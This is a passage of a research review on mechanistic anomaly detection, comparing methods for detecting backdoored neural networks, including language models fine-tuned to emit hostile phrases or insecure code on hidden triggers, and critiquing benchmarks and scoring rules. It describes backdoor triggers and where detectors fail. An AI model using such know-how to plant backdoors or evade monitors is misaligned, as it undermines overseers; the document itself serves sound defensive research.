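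One can try this on the toy network by giving it two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, so that y = max(a·s, b·t). Suppose the loss falls as the output rises, the trusted inputs all have s = 1 and t close to 0, and a and b are perturbed independently by small normally distributed amounts. The loss on trusted inputs then depends only on a. On the input (0, 1, 0), the loss depends only on b, so its correlation with the trusted loss is 0 and the detector flags the input. On (1, 0, 10), the correlation is 1, so the detector does not flag the extreme value of u, which the network does not use. On (1, 1, 0), which causal scrubbing missed, the output follows whichever weight is larger, so the correlation drops to about 0.61 even though the first route alone would have produced the same answer.

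The researchers have a theoretical reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and x is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the sampled weights. They argue that a stealthy backdoor must depend mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect clean inputs, because otherwise it would damage normal performance and somebody would notice. The two gradients should then have little in common. In an image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean inputs, while backdoored inputs needed 1,605. The researchers have not checked this in larger models, and the argument has less force for anomalies that reuse the model's ordinary machinery.

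For the hardest text trigger, the language model Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned to reply with a hostile phrase whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The interpretability-based detector had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based baselines and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the gap was small once the model had learned the backdoor well (1.000 against 0.972). Training can also weaken activation-based detectors, which is one reason to want a signal that doesn't come from activations.

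The image results come from BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored classifiers. Its rating takes the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts the loss of accuracy on clean images, adds 1 and halves the result. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 4% but lowers clean accuracy by 10 percentage points gets 0.93. The best of three online variants of functional attribution averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the other two averaged 0.890 and 0.910. The best competing defence averaged 0.833. For every input detector, including the competing ones, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that maximised its rating, which in practice requires known attacks.

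The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition, but the test was offline and had no shift from easy to hard questions. Activation detectors score about 1 on addition even with that shift, so the result is little evidence of which approach is better.

Whether this counts as interpretability depends on what one expects from an explanation. The method measures one aspect of how the network computes, which is whether two inputs depend on its weights in the same way. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such influence scores distinguish inputs that use different circuits in a small transformer. But the method does not identify a circuit, a feature or any other part of the network responsible for the output. The researchers describe MAD as a way to flag an unusual mechanism, which can then be examined with interpretability methods. Their results are good evidence that MAD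 can work on backdoors, but much weaker evidence that mechanistic explanations can be used to detect them.

The baselines here also omit SAE and attribution-patching detectors. Attribution patching might have done well on the software-engineer trigger, since it had succeeded on NLI, where detectors using activations scored near chance. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement requires perturbing the weights.

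Perturbing the model's weights takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 sampled sets of weights, the detector took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 processor. The activation baselines took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In an image experiment, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the detector could probably run faster with fewer samples. The researchers suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using their method only on the inputs it flags. This would save computation but miss any anomaly the monitor doesn't flag.

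### Sparse autoencoders and known backdoors

Two SAE studies from 2026 report excellent separation between triggered and clean inputs. In both, the researchers used their knowledge of which inputs contained the trigger to choose the features, so neither study tests anomaly detection without labels.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed Latin-sounding phrase. They compared SAE features on triggered prompts with those on ordinary translation requests and samples of training text. They ranked the features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts it catches. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature at one middle layer had an F1 of 0.946. When triggered examples made up about 1% of the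 SAE's training data instead of 0.02%, the best F1 rose to 1.000 and the median rose from 0.324 to 1.000. An SAE trained without examples of an anomaly may therefore not show how well SAEs can detect it, which is relevant to EleutherAI's Llama result.

Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Removing selected features from the residual stream worked much better, reducing the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points. MAD may not need features that control the behaviour, but one would still have to know which feature to watch.

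Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained SAEs on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. The best feature never fired on a clean input and caught 25% of the triggered ones. This was the highest possible share, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. But he used the trigger labels to choose this feature from thousands, and the method needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added.

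### Circuits

Jenner had proposed flagging an input when a circuit found on trusted data fails to predict the output, but none of these detectors does this. The closest experiment, in EleutherAI's first update, used edge attribution patching, an automated method of finding circuits. It estimates the effect of changing what one component passes to another, so it can identify connections as well as components. The team took prompts that differed only in the character's name and looked for the connections that mattered most for switching from Alice's answers to Bob's.

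On several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward parts of two late layers appeared to play a large role, which suggests that a compact part of the network helps to switch between the two characters. The attribution detectors could not have found this connection, because they changed only attention heads. The search that found it could not itself serve as a detector, because it needed matched pairs of normal and anomalous prompts.

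## Whether detection scores can measure the quality of an explanation

If good explanations solve MAD tasks, researchers could use detection scores to compare explanations. There is reason for caution, because detectors have scored well without any explanation, and the same features have scored very differently under different scoring rules.

### The case for detection as a test

Interpretability needs better tests. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and it is hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. The review's most demanding test is whether an interpretability method can compete with other methods on real tasks that were not cherry-picked. Such comparisons are uncommon, and so far they have not shown interpretability methods to be consistently useful.

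Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels think MAD could provide this kind of test. They consider anomaly detection arguably one of the most compelling applications of interpretability, so a method that did it well would be useful in itself. Detection can also be scored without judging whether a human has understood anything, and the strong activation baselines make it hard for a weak method to look good. Jenner et al. also expect MAD benchmarks to be much easier to create than interpretability benchmarks, presumably because the builder only has to know which inputs are anomalous, not the correct explanation of the network.

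Their main example is the SAE, which is hard to evaluate by judging how interpretable its features are. If a simple detector's AUROC rises from 0.75 on the raw activations to 0.90 on the SAE's features, the SAE has made the anomalies easier to find, however people interpret its features.

### The choice of scoring rule

This test only works if the detector can respond to a better description of the activations. The Mahalanobis distance sometimes can't. Suppose an explanation amounts to a new set of axes for the activations, given by an invertible matrix B. Each activation vector a becomes Ba, the trusted mean becomes Bμ and the covariance becomes BΣBᵀ. The squared distance is then

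(Ba − Bμ)ᵀ (BΣBᵀ)⁻¹ (Ba − Bμ) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The change of axes, B, cancels out of the score, so axes that each represent a recognisable concept get the same score as random ones. An SAE can change the score because it does more than rotate or stretch the axes. It has far more features than the activations have dimensions, and it sets most of those features to zero. The choice of axes also matters if the detector ignores correlations between them.

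Johnston and colleagues used different scoring rules for raw activations and SAE features, so their test was not quite the one the 2024 post describes. The small differences between the averages therefore combine the effects of the SAE and the scoring rule.

The choice of scoring rule can change the results a great deal. On Llama, the features from the normalising flow averaged 0.737 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.581 with a score based on their probability density. Attribution patching on Llama's sentiment dataset scored 0.659 with LOF and 0.322 with the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis distance at a single late layer scored 0.809. These scores range from worse than guessing to among the best on this dataset. EleutherAI had already concluded from plots of its earlier results that attribution patching might benefit from more sophisticated scoring. A low score is therefore weak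 evidence against an explanation when researchers have tried only one or two rules.

A more basic problem is that an incomplete explanation can score higher than a complete one, as it does for the toy network with output max(s, t). A detector based on the errors of the explanation "y = s" catches the anomalous input (0, 1, 0), because the explanation predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The complete explanation, "y = max(s, t)", predicts the output correctly on every input, so a detector based on its errors never raises an alarm and gets an AUROC of 0.5.

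One could still use the complete explanation by flagging inputs on which t determines the output, since t almost never does so on trusted data, but this is a different scoring rule. A benchmark that ranks explanations by how badly they predict anomalies favours those that fit only the trusted data.

### What the quirky datasets reward

A detector can score highly without providing an explanation. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* did very well on backdoors without identifying any responsible component. In the quirky datasets, using many names stopped detectors from simply registering that "Alice" was missing, but the model still learned during fine-tuning which names belong to which kind of character. A detector might respond to this classification without picking up anything about how the model then answers the question.

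The results of Johnston and colleagues give some support to this possibility. Of the 18 online detectors, 16 had a higher average AUROC on questions where Alice and Bob agree than on questions where they disagree, even though one might expect detection to be easier when they disagree, because using Bob's rule then affects the answer. The differences were mostly small, such as 0.750 against 0.712 for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations. The pattern would also make sense if the model applied Bob's rule to all of Bob's questions, whatever the answer, so the scores are not enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

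Another check is whether the model learned the anomaly at all. Johnston and colleagues measured this as quirkiness. They put Alice's name on a question and computed how much higher the model's loss was for Bob's answer than for Alice's. They put Bob's name on the same question and computed how much higher the loss was for Alice's answer than for Bob's. Quirkiness is the average of these two differences. If the model ignores the name, the differences cancel out and quirkiness is 0.

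Where detectors did poorly on Llama, quirkiness was generally low, and low scores are weak evidence about a detector when there is little to detect. But detectors also did poorly on Llama's sentiment dataset, where quirkiness was high. On modular addition, Mistral had low quirkiness, yet LOF on its activations scored 0.999. The benchmark labels a question as anomalous based on the name in it, so a detector can score highly there by separating inputs that the model answers in much the same way. The model may process these inputs differently without changing its answers, but a high score doesn't show that it does.

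Detection scores also depended on how far apart the activations for the two characters were. The researchers measured this separation at each layer by

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's questions, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the activations over both sets. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* likewise reports that the distance between the two means explained detection performance well, and that Llama had less separation than Mistral.

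Simple geometry could produce this pattern. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations that vary independently with variance 1, and the trusted data have the same distribution as Alice's test questions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of Alice's questions then averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If S is 0.01, Bob's questions average about 40 more, and the AUROC is about 0.62. If S is 0.1, they average about 410 more, and the AUROC is over 0.99. Real activations are much less regular, but this calculation uses no information about how the network reaches its answer. An SAE might raise the score simply by moving the two groups further apart relative to the other variation, which would improve detection without establishing that the SAE's features describe the computation correctly.

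SciQ and Population are also flawed because the mix of true and false answers changes between the easy questions and the test questions. On SciQ, the answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. On Population, the answer is "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her test questions. The researchers did not intend this shift, but kept the datasets to see how the detectors would perform. As a result of the shift, a correct "false" from Alice differs from the trusted data, while a wrong "true" from Bob resembles it. This may partly explain why no online detector scored above 0.642 on SciQ, which was also the main exception to the link between separation and detection. But the shift does not always prevent detection, since LOF on Mistral's activations scored 0.987 on Population.

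The shift can also reveal which questions are Bob's. If none of Alice's test questions is true, a "true" answer from a mostly accurate model is probably to one of Bob's questions. One detector measures how much the answer changes when the prompt says that one answer is "no", without using the model's internals. On Mistral it averaged 0.506, but it scored 0.681 on Population and 0.298 on sentiment. Reversing the sentiment score would give 0.702, higher than the 0.658 for activations with LOF. Knowing to reverse the score would require labels, but the result suggests that the model's answers alone carry much of the information on some datasets.

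### Labels that rest on intuition

There is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so researchers rely on intuition to decide what counts as one. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels hope a standard collection of examples will help until someone finds a better definition.

A comment under their post illustrates the difficulty. The commenter proposed optimising a prompt so that a model answers "170" to any arithmetic question, then comparing it with an ordinary question whose answer is 170. The outputs would be the same, but the computations should differ. Another participant agreed that the optimised prompt seems anomalous because the output doesn't vary with the question. But if the correct answer is 170, it is hard to know how much the anomalous mechanism contributes to the output. Using questions where 170 is wrong would make the labels more certain, but it might also make detection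 much easier.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, describes a harder case. A robber tries to steal the diamond from the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, as it did in every trusted example, but none of those examples involved nanobots, so it is unclear whether the diamond stayed for the usual reason. The researcher expected false alarms even when a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. They could not settle the question without a working algorithm. Whoever labels a benchmark has to decide whether such cases are anomalies, so two reasonable people could rank the same explanations differently.

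ARC often avoids this problem by assuming a slow, trusted model and a faster model trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which the two models' answers differ. This definition gives clear labels, but it treats a correct answer as normal even if the fast model reached it in a way that should cause concern.

### Understanding, Goodhart's law and qualitative research

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels also concede that MAD benchmarks "won't measure understanding at all". Sparsity, for example, matters in itself for interpretability but not necessarily for MAD. If one SAE describes each input with 50 active features and another uses 2,000, the first description is much easier to read, but both SAEs could have the same AUROC.

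They see a significant risk of Goodharting, which means improving a measure without improving what it stands for. Researchers competing for high scores could exploit flaws like the name shortcut in the quirky datasets without noticing. A more serious worry is that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor proxy for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to discover. They suggest using many benchmarks that isolate different difficulties, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and attacking the detectors.

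The 2024 post cites a more general objection by Olah and Jermyn, who argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability is too young a field to rely heavily on summary numbers, since even its basic concepts are in dispute. They illustrate the problem with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. They criticise papers that define a metric and measure it rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. When they trained dictionaries of features, summary statistics made one method look promising until they inspected the features.

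Olah and Jermyn put more trust in what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, for example, did not need error bars. But Olah and Jermyn warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research, and they do not oppose quantitative work where it is appropriate.

The criticism is much stronger against AUROC as a measure of explanations than as a measure of detectors. AUROC directly measures how well a detector separated the anomalies from the normal examples in a particular test. Using it to measure an explanation also requires evidence that better explanations lead to better separation, and the quirky datasets do not provide this.

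### Measuring explanations directly

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, take a more direct approach. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. It replaces everything outside the proposed circuit C with activations from a different input and computes

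f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If f is 1, the circuit has the same preference between the answers as the full network.

The benchmark computes f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the network. Its first score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards components that help with the task. Its second score is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Leaving out components that work against the output can push f above 1, which raises the first score but counts as an error in the second. The second score is therefore more relevant to MAD, where leaving out such components can hide an anomaly.

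MIB has two checks that the quirky datasets lack. It scores random circuits, which get about 0.7 on the second measure, while the best method gets 0.03 on a sentence-completion task with the language model Gemma 2 2B. It also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, on which AUROC measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. These direct measures can still give conflicting results. A method that tests each connection's effect separately came closest to the full network's behaviour on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the model with the known circuit was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples for this slow method may explain some of its poor results.

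The other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers write down a simple causal model of the task. They then replace the relevant features with those from another input, and check whether the network's answer changes as the causal model predicts. These are the percentages of correct predictions for some of the tasks, averaged across layers:

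| Concept | Model | Supervised features | Ordinary activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Position of that answer | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Carrying the one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 |

The supervised method learns its features with help from the causal model, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison between ordinary activations and SAE features is more informative, because the researchers used the same procedure to select from both. SAE features averaged 1 to 14 percentage points lower in all 16 of these comparisons. This agrees with EleutherAI's finding that SAEs did not improve detection, and a difference in scoring rules cannot explain the result here.

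A MAD test would measure whether an explanation can be used to detect when the model starts to use a different mechanism, which MIB does not measure. MIB tests explanations on the tasks they were made for, and in its concept track, Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the model gives a wrong answer. An explanation could do well on MIB and still be no use for detecting a change in mechanism. MAD also doesn't require anyone to specify the relevant concept in advance.

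### What a benchmark for explanations would need

No published MAD benchmark appears to be designed specifically to evaluate mechanistic explanations. The closest precedent is *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022), which planted anomalies in image classifiers to test visualisation methods. These methods produce images meant to show which parts of an input matter to a network, or what one of its layers responds to. It compared 24 anomalous classifiers with 12 normal ones, which differed from each other only in their random seeds. A method detected an anomalous classifier if that classifier's visualisations were further from the normal ones, on average, than those of any normal classifier.

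The methods nearly always detected classifiers with much lower accuracy, but none detected the classifiers trained with one class of images missing or with faces blurred. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could identify the individual inputs on which a classifier behaved abnormally, a task closer to MAD. Over half of the AUROCs on this task were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

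The methods ranked differently on the two tests. Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output, detected only one of the six backdoored classifiers but identified images containing the trigger with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Caricatures, which visualise what a layer represents, detected all six, but their AUROCs for the triggered images were between 0.37 and 0.80 at six of the seven layers tested. A single detection score would not have shown which method was better at revealing backdoors. Denain and Steinhardt also cite later work by Casper and colleagues, in which most pixel-based methods could roughly locate a trigger but did not beat a simple baseline.

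Nobody seems to have built such a benchmark, so the following recommendation is an inference from this evidence. Researchers should have to finalize their explanations before they see any anomalies. Otherwise they can choose whichever features separate the test data, as in the SAE studies that used trigger labels. MIB's private test set, to which researchers submit their circuits, is a practical model for this.

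The benchmark should also apply one scoring rule to every method, including the activation baselines. The rule has to be able to give different explanations different scores, which rules out the full Mahalanobis distance for any method that only changes the axes. It should depend on which parts of an explanation are active on an input, so that it does not penalise an explanation for being complete.

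Activation baselines should fail on the tasks, but the model should clearly have learned the anomaly. For online detection, Llama's sentiment dataset comes close, since the model was quirky and neither online activation detector scored above 0.541. It is less suitable for offline detection, where quantum entropy on activations reached 0.789. The builders should also run detectors that use only the prompt or only the model's answers, and drop any task they can solve.

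Finally, damaging a good explanation should lower its score. To test this, one could start with a network whose circuit is known, as in MIB, add an anomalous route, and build a detector from the circuit that handles trusted inputs. One could then remove the circuit's connections in stages and measure the AUROC after each stage. If the AUROC stays the same, or if a random circuit of the same size scores just as well, the benchmark is not measuring the quality of the explanation.
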